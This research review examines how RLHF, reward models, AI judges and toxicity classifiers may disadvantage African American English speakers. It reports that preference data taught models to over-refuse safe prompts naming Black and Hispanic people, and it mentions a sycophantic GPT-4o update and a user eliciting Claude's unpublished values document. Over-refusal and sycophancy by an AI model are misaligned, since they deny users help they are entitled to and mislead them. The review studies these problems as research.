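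Human feedback shows most clearly in style. User approval was one of several reward signals behind the sycophantic GPT-4o update of 2025. OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* credit user feedback for changes to tone, relevance and conversational flow in a March 2026 update to one of its chat models. They don't explain whether OpenAI turned this feedback into preference pairs or only used it to decide what to fix. Human reviewers also rated o3-pro, a reasoning model from June 2025, higher for clarity than o3, which uses the same underlying model.

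If this pattern is general, written policy now governs most decisions about serious harm, and people's preferences matter most for tone. Labelers would then have less opportunity to call a dialect dangerous, but their taste, or users' taste, may still decide whether it sounds right in an assistant's answer.

### Rules on grammar, tone and accent

OpenAI's October 2025 style rules require answers to have "correct spelling, grammar, and punctuation". They don't mention dialect or define "correct". A linguist would say that *he be at work by eight* is correct in AAE, but a judge applying the rule would more likely take SAE as the standard. The rule is only a guideline, so a user who asks for an answer in AAE should get one.

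The Model Spec is less clear about how the model should respond when a user writes in AAE without asking for a particular style. Its default is a professional tone, with answers that a user could show to a coworker, teacher or doctor, but the user's tone can change that default. In one example, a user opens with "yooooooooo", and the approved reply is "Yo! What's up?" with a smiling emoji. A model following that example could mistake AAE for casualness and give a jokey answer to a serious question about a lease.

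Under the rules for voice conversations, by contrast, the assistant should not change its accent unless the user explicitly asks, though it should be willing to speak in any accent, without stereotypes. The model may therefore pick up a user's written dialect without being asked if dialect is like tone, but not if it is like an accent. There are reasonable arguments for both approaches, since some AAE speakers might find an answer in AAE welcoming, and others might feel that a machine was imitating them.

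Another example in the voice rules is headed "Speaking more intelligently shouldn't affect the voice or accent", an unusually direct statement that an accent is no sign of intelligence. But the approved answer makes a question sound more intelligent by replacing plain words with phrases like "May I inquire", so formal vocabulary still counts as a mark of intelligence.

Two other rules relate to dialect indirectly. Under one, the assistant should not make unprompted comments about a user, such as suggesting recipes based on their traditional clothes. Guessing a user's race from their grammar would seem to break this rule. Under the other, the assistant should assume that users have goals like those of an "average, reasonable human being". This rule concerns goals rather than language, but an average reader is a poor guide to AAE. In Rickford's small test, most of the white participants misunderstood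 *She bin married*.

In its summaries of the December 2025 and August 2026 revisions, OpenAI describes new guidance on teenagers, false premises and the model's own limits, but mentions no change to the rules on grammar, tone or accent.

### Who writes the rules

Written rules make it much easier to see whose norms a model is supposed to follow. Bai and colleagues point out that publishing tens of thousands of preference labels reveals little, because nobody can work out their combined effect. Anyone can read a constitution and object to a particular sentence. *On OpenAI's Model Spec 2.0*, for example, is a long, detailed outside critique of an earlier version of the Model Spec.

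We also know who writes the principles. Amanda Askell and Joe Carlsmith wrote most of Claude's constitution, with contributions from many people inside and outside Anthropic and from several Claude models. At OpenAI, dozens of people have written parts of the Model Spec, any employee can propose a change, and staff from several departments approve the final text. OpenAI was pleasantly surprised that its staff could often reach real consensus. But they all work for one company, so their agreement is weak evidence that hundreds of millions of users would agree.

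Users may not be able to read a model's written norms unless the developer publishes them. In late 2025, before Anthropic released the new constitution, a user named Richard Weiss got Claude Opus 4.5 to reproduce a long, unpublished document about its values. According to Willison, Askell soon confirmed that Anthropic had used the document in training.

The move to written rules may have made less difference to whose norms count than it seems. Researchers' instructions and OpenAI's screening test already shaped the labelers' choices in 2022. Now the companies state their norms directly. Labelers have lost much of their discretion over what counts as harmful, and a good part of it has passed to the AI judge, which has to interpret the rules because no document can define all its terms.

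Bai and colleagues wrote that a larger set of stakeholders should redevelop their ad hoc principles, and that developers should adapt them to where people will use the model. OpenAI has sought wider participation through a programme it calls collective alignment. It credits this public input for several improvements in the September 2025 revision of the Model Spec, though its release note doesn't list them. The same revision replaced flat refusals with "safe completion", in which the model briefly explains what it can't do and helps with the rest. This is close to what Anthropic wanted from its non-evasive assistant in 2022.

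Public input can still leave minorities outvoted. Wu and colleagues put the number of AAE speakers at 30 million, which is about 9% of the US population, so a random panel of 1,000 Americans would include around 90 of them. They would lose any vote on which they disagreed with most of the others. Still, a panel voting on rules may treat them better than a panel comparing answers. Many people who would pick the SAE answer out of habit would probably also support a rule against penalising dialect, if someone on the panel proposed it. Asking people for principles gives them a chance to correct for such habits. This is the best argument for written rules on dialect, though it works only if the judge applies the rule as the panel meant it.

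### Can an AI judge be fair to dialect?

Bai and colleagues did not test whether their judge treated dialects alike. Wu and colleagues found a bias towards standard English, and reward models inherit leanings from pretraining. Neither finding shows that a model would rate the same content as more harmful in AAE, but both give some reason to doubt that a judge is neutral.

A small bias could enter through a few principles. Suppose 4 of the 16 mention politeness, and under those the judge prefers an SAE answer to the same answer in AAE with probability 0.7. Under the other 12 it is indifferent. The average label is

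(4/16) × 0.7 + (12/16) × 0.5 = 0.55

which is exactly the 55/45 preference that, with β = 0.1, became an 88/12 split in the ideal policy's wording. Bai and colleagues found that drawing on many principles made the reward model more robust. This can average out the quirks of individual principles, but it can't remove a bias that belongs to the judge.

Step-by-step reasoning can make the problem worse. When the judge reasoned before choosing, it usually committed itself, with a probability near 0 or 1. The researchers found that training went better when they limited these labels to between 0.4 and 0.6. As a result, any firm choice becomes a label of 0.6, whether the judge was rejecting instructions for a crime or a turn of phrase. If it consistently decided that the SAE wording was slightly more polite, the reward gap between the two wordings would be ln(0.6/0.4), or about 0.4. With the same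 β and an even start, the ideal policy would use the SAE wording 98% of the time. (The probabilities in both examples are invented, and real training stops well short of the ideal policy.)

Replacing many labelers with one judge also removes disagreement. Among 40 labelers, a few may speak AAE and read *He be at work by eight* as an ordinary sentence. If the judge misreads the sentence, it may well misread it in every comparison, and the data will contain no conflicting labels to reveal the mistake.

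An AI judge is much easier to test for dialect bias than a group of people. A developer could ask AAE speakers to write answers in both AAE and standard English, check that the meaning is the same, and have the judge compare each version with the same third answer. If the judge's probability of preferring the answer changes between versions, the wording caused the change. The developer should also swap the order of the answers, in case the judge favours the first one, and repeat the test with the user's message in AAE. A human labeler who saw the same answer twice would soon guess the purpose of the test, but a model can judge each version in a separate conversation with no memory of the other.

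OpenAI's Model Spec Evals, released in March 2026, use a small number of examples to check models against as many of the Model Spec's statements as possible. Running the same examples in AAE would show whether a model follows the rules equally well in both varieties.

If a judge failed, the obvious remedy would be to add another principle that it should ignore dialect. This would probably help when the judge identifies AAE as a dialect, but much less when it only rates the sentence as rude, because it then has no cue to apply the principle.

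## When labelers mistake dialect for offence

Human labelers can also mistake a harmless sentence in AAE for a rude one. The best evidence comes from research on hate speech, where people label tweets and comments as offensive to train software to detect similar posts.

### What makes words offensive

Offence is a listener's judgment about what a speaker said in a particular setting. The same words can get a different judgment if the speaker, listener or setting changes.

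Suppose a Black man greets a Black friend with "Wussup" and the n-word. Between them, the word may be a friendly term of address, like *bro*. If a white stranger says the same thing to either of them, it is a slur. *IYKYK (But AI Doesn't)* (Chance, Pattichis et al., 2026) calls such words reclaimed slurs, because the people they once demeaned now use them to express solidarity or pride. A labeler who sees only the text has to guess who is speaking to whom.

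Profanity can also be harmless in AAE, where "I saw his ass yesterday" just means "I saw him yesterday". In *The Risk of Racial Bias in Hate Speech Detection*, Sap, Card and colleagues (2019) tested both sentences on the Perspective API, a widely used toxicity classifier from Google's subsidiary Jigsaw. The AAE version scored 95% for toxicity and the other 6%. A greeting with the n-word scored 90%, against 7% for "What's up, bro!" AAE speakers understand all four phrases as non-toxic.

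A chatbot doesn't belong to a community that has reclaimed the n-word, so a labeler may have good reason to mark down a response that uses it, even if the user used the word in a friendly way. But most features of AAE, such as habitual *be* and the missing copula, are inoffensive no matter who uses them.

### Tweets with and without context

Sap and colleagues examined two collections of tweets that crowdworkers had labeled for toxic language, one of about 25,000 tweets and the other of about 100,000. They estimated the probability that each tweet was in African American English, using a program trained on 60 million geotagged tweets and US census data. That probability had a correlation of 0.42 with the label "offensive" in the smaller collection and 0.35 with "abusive" in the larger one.

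These correlations don't prove that the labelers were wrong. The smaller collection began with a search for terms from a hate speech database, which probably brought in many reclaimed slurs. Labelers marked 77% of its tweets "offensive". Sap and colleagues assume that the average tweet is equally toxic in every dialect, and they acknowledge that checking this would require a deep understanding of social norms.

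Their experiment is better evidence because it kept the tweets the same and changed what labelers knew. They took 1,351 tweets from the two collections and got five ratings of each in every condition, using different workers each time. One group saw only the tweet, another also saw its likely dialect, and a third was asked to consider the author's likely race. The table gives the share of ratings that called an AAE tweet offensive.

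| What labelers saw or considered | Offensive to you | Could offend anyone |
|---|---|---|
| Tweet only | 26.9% | 42.5% |
| Likely dialect | 23.2% | 33.1% |
| Author's likely race | 18.0% | 30.1% |

All the differences from the first row were statistically significant except the fall from 26.9% to 23.2%. About a quarter of the judgments that a tweet could offend someone therefore depended on workers not having the context. The lower figures are not necessarily correct, though, because some of the tweets were presumably abusive in any dialect, and Sap and colleagues mention that workers may have changed their answers to avoid seeming prejudiced. Three quarters of the workers were white.

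### Which labelers are harsher

*Annotators with Attitudes* (Sap, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) tested whether labelers' identities and beliefs predict their ratings. In the first of two studies, 641 Americans rated 15 posts for how offensive and how racist they were. Five posts were in AAE, five contained swearing and five were hostile to Black people. Participants then answered questions about their politics and attitudes, including a standard questionnaire on racist beliefs.

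Labelers with stronger racist beliefs tended to rate the anti-Black posts as less racist, with a strong correlation of −0.57. They also tended to rate posts in AAE as more racist, but that correlation was only 0.09, which accounts for less than 1% of the variation. Sap and colleagues suggest that some people rate AAE posts as racist because they recognise the dialect as Black and consider any reference to race racist.

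Contrary to the researchers' expectations, white and Black participants did not differ significantly in how offensive they found the AAE posts. This doesn't rule out prejudice in either group, because the study compared raters with each other and so can't show whether all of them judged AAE more harshly than they would have judged the same posts in standard English.

The second study, which was more like ordinary labeling, had 173 participants and 571 posts. Two white conservatives, two white liberals and two Black participants rated each post. This time the AAE posts could include swearing and slurs. Conservatives and people with traditional values rated these posts as more offensive. The association was especially strong for posts containing the n-word, which raters judged considerably more racist the more conservative they were. Much of the reaction may therefore be to vocabulary rather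 than grammar.

Goyal, Rosen and colleagues (2022), in *Is Your Toxicity My Toxicity?*, found that raters' identities significantly affected their labels. But the comments they rated often mentioned identity groups, so the raters were judging what people said about a group rather than the group's dialect.

### How a classifier learns the dialect

A toxicity classifier learns which features of a text predict the label. Suppose labelers judge 1,000 posts in AAE and 1,000 in SAE, and 100 posts in each set are abusive. They catch all the abuse but also mark 20% of the harmless AAE posts and 5% of the harmless SAE posts as toxic. They therefore label 280 AAE posts and 145 SAE posts as toxic, so the odds of a toxic label are about 2.3 times as high in AAE.

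A classifier that predicts these labels well will raise its odds by about that factor when it sees spellings like *erbody*. If it gives an SAE post a 40% chance of being toxic, it will give the AAE equivalent about 60%. A platform that deletes everything above 50% will then delete only the AAE post. (These numbers are invented, but the mechanism requires only that labelers make more false accusations in one dialect than in the other.)

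The classifier that Sap and colleagues trained on the smaller collection showed this pattern. It marked as offensive 46.3% of the AAE tweets that labelers had not called offensive, compared with 9.0% for white-aligned English, the researchers' term for wording typical of white users. Yet its overall accuracy was higher on AAE (94.3% against 87.5%), so a developer who checked only accuracy would have concluded that it worked better for AAE speakers. *Racial Bias in Hate Speech and Abusive Language Detection Datasets* found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets, according to the review *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* (2026).

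Perspective was also trained on labels from crowdworkers who saw text without context. In a pilot test with the 571 posts, Sap and colleagues found that its scores for AAE posts matched the racism ratings of people who believe in one "correct" English more closely than the ratings of other people. The scores also matched white raters' ratings slightly more closely than Black raters' ratings, though that difference could be due to chance.

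Ouyang and colleagues used Perspective alongside human ratings to test InstructGPT for toxicity. They did not use its scores as a reward, so its biases did not affect the model's training. But a model that avoided African American English could have scored as less toxic without being any less harmful.

### Detoxification and its cost to AAE

Developers have also used toxicity labels to change what a language model writes, which researchers call detoxification. Xu, Pathak and colleagues tried four methods on GPT-2 in *Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (2021). One trained the model further on non-toxic comments. Another used a classifier to adjust the model's internal state as it wrote, and a third combined GPT-2's probabilities with those of a second model. The simplest generated ten continuations and kept the one a classifier rated least toxic.

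The researchers measured the models' perplexity on non-toxic AAE tweets and their equivalents in white-aligned English. The worse a model predicts a text, the higher its perplexity. GPT-2's perplexity was already about three times as high on the AAE tweets as on the equivalents. With the third method at the strongest setting tested, the ratio was almost 400. That setting is extreme, but the gap widened steadily as detoxification became stronger.

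Crowdworkers also compared the detoxified models' continuations of 50 AAE and 50 white-aligned openings with the original model's. All four methods reduced toxicity, but the continuations were worse for AAE than for white-aligned English, and especially likely to stray off topic. One model continued an AAE sentence about a man disrespecting a woman with "Mine uh unlimited number of vistors u".

Xu and colleagues attribute this to labels that associate AAE with toxicity. That is plausible, but they trained on online comments and tested on tweets, and AAE tweets may resemble those comments less than other tweets do. Repeating the experiment with corrected labels would separate the two causes. The result is still relevant to RLHF because keeping the best of ten continuations is a simple way to optimise against a learned score, and strengthening detoxification is much like lowering β.

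### Newer classifiers and datasets

Perspective will close at the end of 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*. *Bye Bye Perspective API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) describes it as the de facto standard for automated toxicity measurement, so its scores will remain in the research literature for a long time.

Newer systems still have trouble with context. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective and OpenAI's, with five million queries. The services too often flagged reclaimed slurs and harmless content about Black people, and they missed hate speech in coded language.

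Many platforms are now turning to language models that read a written policy. *Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight such systems and Perspective on 300 posts containing one of three slurs. At least five members of the relevant community had judged each post. Agreement with the majority judgment, measured by Cohen's kappa (0 is chance-level agreement and 1 is perfect), ranged from −0.10 to 0.30 overall, and no system exceeded 0.04 for the n-word. One system, WildGuard, flagged every reclaimed use as harmful, though its developers built it to check requests to chatbots rather than social media posts.

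Part of the problem is that the community members whose judgments serve as the standard hardly agreed with each other about the n-word posts. The posts and judgments came from Chance and colleagues, who measured agreement of 0.06 on Krippendorff's alpha, where 0 is the level expected from random labeling. With so little consensus, no system could match it closely. The dataset keeps every individual judgment, though, an improvement on older collections that kept only the majority label.

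Slurs are a small part of AAE, so testing the whole dialect is more informative. *Large Language Models Reproduce Racial Stereotypes When Used for Text Annotation* (2026) reports that 18 of 19 language models rated AAE texts as more toxic than SAE texts, by 0.091 on average. All 19 rated AAE texts lower for professional tone, by 0.774 on average, one of the largest effects in the study. Developers who replace labelers with these models would therefore keep the bias, which would probably affect judgments of tone more than toxicity.

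### Does this carry over to RLHF?

Labelers in RLHF could produce the same bias through their choices. If some find AAE ruder, they will choose answers written in it slightly less often. The reward model will then learn to score those answers lower, and the policy will learn to avoid them. The evidence differs for each of these steps.

| Step | Evidence |
|---|---|
| Labelers judge harm by intuition | Documented for Anthropic's 2022 data |
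| Some hear AAE as more offensive | Measured on tweets |
| They choose an SAE answer over an equivalent one in AAE | Inferred from the tweet ratings |
| The reward model learns the preference | Follows from the pairwise loss; measured score gaps could also come from pretraining |
| The policy avoids AAE or handles it worse | Follows from the formula for the ideal policy; measured in detoxified GPT-2 |

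Mire and colleagues are rightly cautious about the third step, writing that the perceived obscenity of AAE "could" make some annotators judge answers differently.

That step is also the weakest because labelers compare answers written by models, and models rarely write in AAE. When both answers are in SAE, a labeler can't penalise one for its dialect. The user's message may be in AAE, and a labeler who finds it coarse may think less of the whole conversation. But if this lowers their opinion of both answers equally, the effect cancels out, since the pairwise loss depends only on the gap between the scores.

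A message in AAE can still affect the data if it changes which answer the labeler prefers. For example, a labeler who misreads a friendly message as hostile may prefer a refusal to a helpful reply. Red teaming could also link AAE with refusal, even if labelers chose between answers without prejudice. If they often used or imitated AAE when trying to provoke the model, the dialect would appear in the reward model's training data mainly in conversations where refusing was the better response.

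### What Anthropic's data teach

*Beyond the Safety Bundle* (Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues, 2024) found evidence of this kind of association in Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, though for the names of groups rather than for dialect. The dataset is the public version of Bai and colleagues' comparisons, and other developers have used it to train more than 200 models.

The researchers first read about 4,200 of the answers that labelers had preferred as less harmful. Only 11.8% were acceptable, meaning that the model refused for safety reasons or explained the problem. Another 44.5% were failures, such as nonsense or a request to repeat the question, and 43.7% were harmful answers that labelers chose because the alternative was worse. Only one researcher judged each conversation, but the results still suggest that a model trained on this data could easily learn that a confused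 apology is a safe answer.

They then used DPO to train three small models on different versions of the data. Models trained only on the helpful conversations almost never refused. After training on the full dataset, GPT-2 refused 61% of unsafe prompts and 34% of safe ones. Its refusals of safe prompts depended heavily on the group named. It refused 92% of safe prompts that mentioned African Americans and 88% of those that mentioned Hispanic people, compared with 30% for "young" and 20% for "older".

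Words such as "Muslim" and "Jewish" were more common in the harmlessness prompts, while "young" and "old" were more common in the helpfulness prompts. To test whether this imbalance mattered, the researchers removed every conversation whose prompt contained any of 50 identity terms and retrained the models. Refusals of safe prompts fell for almost every group, but refusals of unsafe prompts fell too, so some of the improvement may have come from weaker safety training overall.

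The experiment was also limited because the models were old and small, and because the researchers detected refusals by searching for phrases such as "I'm sorry", which also appear in confused answers. But it shows that preference data can teach a model to treat a harmless feature of a prompt as a warning sign. AAE could become such a feature if it appeared often enough in the harmlessness data, but Chehbouni and colleagues' test does not measure whether it did.

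### Better labels

One remedy is to give labelers more context. In Sap and colleagues' experiment, a note about dialect reduced the share of AAE tweets judged potentially offensive by nine percentage points. In RLHF, the note could also explain what an AAE message means, so that a labeler would not think *She bin married* means she is divorced. Telling labelers the author's likely race had a slightly larger effect, but it requires guessing people's race from their grammar and invites labelers to apply stereotypes. Context is unlikely to settle disagreements over slurs. When Chance and colleagues asked community members to assume that an author belonged to their own group, agreement on whether to report a post was only 0.18, compared with 0.15 when they assumed the author was an outsider.

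Written context has mixed effects on AI judges. Chance and Chang added definitions of reclaimed and derogatory use to the prompt, which helped GPT-4o and Gemma 2 but made Llama 3 and WildChat worse. They also told ShieldGemma, a moderation model from Google, that reclaimed language doesn't violate the policy. Its estimated probability of a violation fell by 0.13 for reclaimed uses, but also by 0.06 for derogatory ones.

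Another remedy is to hire labelers who speak the dialect. Rickford's small test with *She bin married* suggests that they are much less likely to misunderstand a message. They may still disagree about what is offensive. Chance and colleagues recruited only six people to judge the n-word posts, through professional networks such as Black in AI, and even this fairly similar group hardly agreed. Since Sap and colleagues found no significant difference between Black and white raters on AAE, developers should select for knowledge of the dialect rather than for race.

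Developers could also ask labelers to rate tone and harm separately. The collection of about 25,000 tweets, which had separate labels for "offensive" and "hate speech", gives some support for this. AAE had a correlation of 0.42 with "offensive" and −0.06 with "hate speech". Each tweet could have only one label, so the large number of "offensive" labels partly explains the −0.06. In the larger collection, AAE had a correlation of 0.14 with "hateful", still well below its 0.35 with "abusive".

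For RLHF, labelers would say which of two answers was more harmful and, separately, which had the better tone. A developer could train a reward model on each set of choices and give tone less weight, or let users adjust that weight. A labeler's stated dislike of someone's grammar would then not count as a judgment of harm, but this would not remove all prejudice from the harm ratings. In the 641-person study, participants with more racist beliefs were more likely to call AAE posts racist, the more serious charge, but not more likely to call them offensive.

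## Dialect preferences in reward models

A reward model can disadvantage AAE speakers in three ways. It can predict people's choices less accurately when the text is in AAE, score an answer in AAE below the same answer in SAE, or reward an assistant for replying in SAE to a user who wrote in AAE. Lower accuracy is a fault, and so is a lower score if only the dialect differs. Rewarding replies in SAE is harder to judge because AAE speakers don't all want a chatbot to use their dialect.

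Mire and colleagues tested 17 publicly available models for all three. Twelve were separate reward models, and five were language models trained with DPO, for which the researchers calculated the implied reward.

### Converting text to AAE by rule

To test the same text in both varieties, Mire and colleagues took the 1,843 items without computer code from RewardBench, a collection of prompts that each come with a better and a worse answer. They ran the prompts and answers through two programs. VALUE applies ten rules, mostly grammatical, and PhonATe respells words to suggest AAE pronunciation.

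Speakers of African American English (AAE) had checked both programs, VALUE and PhonATe. Three speakers found that each VALUE rule gave an acceptable result at least 91.4% of the time. Linguistics students who speak AAE rated PhonATe's output 4.69 out of 5 for preserving meaning, but only 3.01 for naturalness.

Converting text to AAE by rule is cheap and consistent, which makes large matched tests possible, but errors accumulate in long texts. If an answer needs ten changes and each has a 91.4% chance of being right, the chance of at least one mistake is about 59%. The converted answers contain spellings that probably no AAE speaker uses, such as "divusity" for *diversity* and "eat otha" for *each other*. They averaged 0.10 on a dialect classifier's AAE score, compared with 0.39 for texts by human AAE writers.

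### Lower accuracy on AAE

The 17 models gave the better answer the higher score on 70% to 89% of the original items. All of them did worse on the converted items, by 1 to 7 percentage points (4 on average). The drop was statistically significant for 12 of the 17.

For the SAE prompt "What is my partner's iPhone PIN?", one of the DPO models scored a polite refusal above the answer "1234". For the converted version, "What my partner iPhone PIN?", it scored "1234" higher. The model was only scoring existing answers, though Mire and colleagues describe this as leaking private information.

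The conversion also changed one answer much more than the other. The refusal now said that a PIN should be known only "to deh owner of deh device", and it was missing some necessary words. The other answer, "1234", contains nothing to convert. The model may therefore have scored the refusal lower because it was garbled, regardless of how it interpreted the question. An assistant would normally write its refusal in SAE, so the example doesn't show that an AAE speaker would get the PIN. The more garbled answer also scored lower on a question about identity theft, where a long definition full of spellings like "deatals" was ranked below a one-line refusal with a single damaged word.

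The average drop is also no larger than the drop other rewording can cause. In *reWordBench*, Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues (2025) used a language model to paraphrase RewardBench prompts and answers without changing the dialect. A conventionally trained reward model lost 5 points of accuracy on ordinary chat and 12 on safety items. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different models and items, but it suggests that much of the drop on AAE could come from unfamiliar wording in general. That would still be unfair to AAE speakers, who could have this problem in most of their messages, while SAE speakers have it only when they use an unusual phrase.

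Mire and colleagues suggest a similar explanation. The public training data they could find, which covered 13 of the models, had an average AAE score between 0.05 and 0.08. A more realistic test would convert only the prompt to AAE and leave both answers in SAE, since a reward model would usually have to judge SAE answers when a user writes in AAE.

### Lower scores for AAE

The researchers next compared the scores of matching texts, whether or not the model ranked the better answer first. They reported the gap as an effect size, the average difference in score divided by a measure of how much the scores vary. By convention, 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large.

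Every model favoured SAE on the converted answers, with effect sizes from 0.44 to 1.03, but their preferences differed on 2,365 pairs of human-written texts, mostly AAE tweets and their SAE versions.

| Texts and models | Favour SAE | Favour AAE | No significant difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Converted answers, all 17 models | 17 | 0 | 0 |
| Human-written pairs, 12 separate reward models | 5 | 5 | 2 |
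| Human-written pairs, 5 DPO models | 1 | 4 | 0 |

The largest effect favouring AAE was 0.65, nearly twice the largest favouring SAE (0.34). So the claim that reward models generally score AAE lower depends on the converted text.

The unnatural conversions are an obvious possible explanation for the lower scores. A reward model that gives lower scores to misspelled answers would do so for "deatals" in any dialect, and Mire and colleagues did not test SAE texts with a similar number of misspellings as a control. *LLMs Silently Correct African American English*, a study of real tweets, cites evidence that artificial AAE instead understates the effects of the real dialect. Both can be true, since conversion rules can leave out features that speakers use and add errors that they don't make.

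But the human-written test also has weaknesses. Reward models learn to score answers to prompts, and the researchers had to leave the prompt empty. Without a prompt, a DPO model's score shows only whether training made a tweet more or less probable, which has little to do with how well it answers anything. This may be why the three strongest preferences for AAE all came from DPO models. Tweets are also unlike what an assistant normally writes, and a model that penalises AAE in a formal explanation might not penalise it in a joke between friends. To settle the question, researchers would need AAE speakers to write natural AAE answers to realistic prompts.

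Mire and colleagues also measured the correlation between each text's AAE score and its reward. A negative correlation means texts more like AAE tend to get lower rewards. (This interpretation is reversed in one sentence of the paper but correct in the results caption.) On the converted set, 11 correlations were significantly negative, five were significantly positive and one was close to zero. On the human-written texts, the correlations ranged from −0.32 to 0.38, with nine negative and eight positive.

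The paper presents the nine negative correlations as partly reconciling the human-written results with the converted ones. That seems generous, because nine to eight is the most even split possible among 17 models. The correlations also compare texts on different subjects, so what a tweet is about can affect the result. Qwen1.5-7B-Chat, for instance, scored the SAE version higher within pairs, but overall gave higher rewards to texts that were more like AAE.

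### Rewarding a switch to SAE

In their last experiment, Mire and colleagues kept the prompt the same and changed the dialect of the answer. All 17 models scored the SAE answer higher, with effect sizes from 0.34 to 0.85 when the prompt was in AAE and from 0.39 to 0.96 when it was in SAE.

The average effect was 0.57 for AAE prompts and 0.62 for SAE prompts, so the user's dialect made very little difference, and the models gave almost no credit for matching it. The apparent preference for switching dialects mostly reflects the same low scores for converted answers as before, and the same doubts about spelling apply. Still, whatever caused these scores, a policy trained on them would learn to answer AAE speakers in SAE.

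Kou, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Answering in the User's Variety*, measured the effect of matching separately. They studied ten series of open models whose developers had released a version after each stage of training. Native speakers put 287 requests into six varieties of English, including AAE, Singlish (Colloquial Singapore English), and British and Australian English. The researchers then calculated how much the DPO stage had raised or lowered the log-probability per token, g, of replies that differed only in dialect features. For AAE, the matching bonus is

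[ g(AAE reply, AAE request) − g(SAE reply, AAE request) ] − [ g(AAE reply, SAE request) − g(SAE reply, SAE request) ]

The difference is positive if training favoured an AAE reply more for an AAE speaker than for an SAE speaker. Subtracting the second bracket removes any general bias against AAE replies.

The bonus for AAE was negative in nine of the ten series. In OLMo-2-7B, a model from the Allen Institute for AI, it was −0.018 per token, which adds up to −1.8 over a 100-token reply. At that length, DPO moved the odds against the AAE reply by a further factor of about six when the user had written in AAE. British and Australian spelling had no detectable penalty of this kind in nine of the ten series.

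Kou and colleagues found that DPO favoured matching British and Australian spelling over matching AAE and Singlish in all ten series, after adjusting for length and for how likely each reply was before DPO. The difference between spelling and grammar as kinds of feature could explain some of this, but Singlish particles, which are vocabulary, also got the opposite sign from British spelling in seven series. A bigger reservation is that the researchers chose this analysis after registering their plans. Their registered analysis pointed the same way in nine series but was statistically clear in only two.

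### Newer reward models and other dialects

In *The Dialect Tax*, Elle (2026) looked for dialect differences at each stage of building a language model. Tokenisers, which split text into tokens, used about 0.07 more tokens per word for AAE tweets than for their SAE versions. Models were also less accurate on AAE problems, and making them process text one character at a time did not consistently improve this, so tokenisation can't be the whole explanation.

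For pretraining, Elle calculated gradients, the adjustments that training on a text would make to a model's parameters. The gradients for the SAE and AAE versions of the same reasoning problem had an average similarity of 0.35, where 1 means that they point in the same direction. Two unrelated problems in SAE scored 0.57, and an SAE problem with 15% of its characters deleted scored 0.36 against the intact version. By this measure, changing the dialect altered the training signal about as much as deleting those characters, even though the meaning stayed the same. Reward models may inherit some of this unfamiliarity with AAE.

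Elle then tested ten newer reward models with 3 to 70 billion parameters. Each model scored the same correct answer after an SAE version of a problem and after a version that AAE speakers had rewritten. Five models gave a higher score after the SAE version, three gave a higher score after the AAE version, and two showed no significant difference. Scores tended to be higher after SAE for algorithm problems and after AAE for logic and planning problems, but all the effects by task were small, at 0.25 or less. Two reward models from the Allen Institute, built on the base and instruction-tuned versions of the same 8-billion-parameter Llama model, favored opposite dialects.

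These differences would not affect the ideal policy, because they are between scores for answers to different prompts, and the ideal policy depends only on score differences between answers to the same prompt. The results are therefore good evidence that dialect affects reward models' scores, but not that training with those models would harm speakers of African American English.

The result was different for single tokens. Elle asked for "the greatest thing ever" in one word or subword and had the reward models score tokens that occurred only in the dialect texts or only in the SAE texts. The dialect tokens scored higher, with an average effect size of 0.27. The effect was about 0.4 for Chicano and Singaporean English, 0.24 for AAE, 0.13 for Appalachian English and close to zero for Indian English. But the SAE tokens included "Calculate" and "regardless", which are strange answers in any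 dialect. The difference may reflect which words the texts happened to contain more than prejudice.

Most evidence on other varieties concerns language models or their data. *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others* (2026) found that four language models preferred a prestigious variety of Egyptian Arabic to a less prestigious one about 80% of the time, though the multilingual Llama-3.1-8B did so only 50% of the time. *How Does "English (US)" Become the Default?* (2026) counted American and British forms in public training data and found that 81% of those in the preference, reward-modelling and safety sets were American. Even a prestigious variety such as British English can therefore be underrepresented in the data.

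Newer reward models won't necessarily be fairer. *Better Reward Models Are Not Always Less Biased* (2026) found that scores on standard quality benchmarks were a poor predictor of social bias. The direction of the bias also differed between models, so developers need to test the particular reward model they use.

### From a biased score to a biased assistant

A reward model affects users only through the policy it trains. A low score for AAE can discourage the policy from using AAE only if the policy sometimes writes in it during training, and poor accuracy on AAE messages can make answers worse only if the training prompts include such messages. AAE is probably rare in both the policy's writing and the prompts. Kou and colleagues found that their dialect detectors flagged fewer than 1% of the prompts in two public sets of preference data. A policy could then learn very little about AAE directly,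 and would treat AAE speakers based on what it had learned from SAE.

If the policy does encounter AAE often enough, a small gap in score can become a large difference in behaviour, as the formula for the ideal policy shows. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026) makes the same argument for any systematic error in labelers' choices, but notes that the size of the effect in real systems "remains to be measured".

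Other biases in a reward model's scores do pass to the assistants trained on them. Researchers have shown this for length, and *BiasReducer* (2026) adds evidence from two small language models. Correcting the scores for verbosity and sycophancy made the models trained on them less verbose and less sycophantic, without lowering the quality of their answers.

No one has tested how a reward model's scoring of dialect affects the finished assistant. Neither Mire and colleagues nor Elle trained any policies. The obvious experiment is to train two assistants from the same starting model, using reward models that differ only in how they score dialect, and then compare how the assistants treat AAE speakers. Kou and colleagues came closest, but they changed the preference pairs instead of a reward model.

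### Remedies

A developer who wants a reward model to give the same content the same score in any dialect can add that goal to the model's training. Wu, Yasunaga and colleagues did this for paraphrases by penalising differences between the scores of a text and a reworded version. They tested the model on many kinds of altered text, including typos and distracting additions. The table compares its accuracy with that of a conventionally trained model.

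| Items | Original text, standard training | Original text, paraphrase training | Altered text, standard training | Altered text, paraphrase training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat | 93.6% | 90.5% | 78.3% | 82.6% |
| Hard chat | 70.6% | 66.4% | 54.1% | 57.7% |
| Safety | 84.6% | 78.9% | 75.3% | 73.1% |
| Reasoning | 86.6% | 84.9% | 65.9% | 69.1% |

The method improved accuracy on altered text in three of the four categories, but somewhat reduced accuracy on the original text. On safety items it reduced accuracy on both, so the smaller gap between them is not an improvement. In tests of whole assistants, answers produced with the new reward model beat those produced with the standard one in up to 59% of comparisons. The researchers did not test dialect, but pairs of AAE and SAE texts could replace the paraphrases. The pairs would need to be natural, or the reward model would mainly learn to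 tolerate spelling mistakes.

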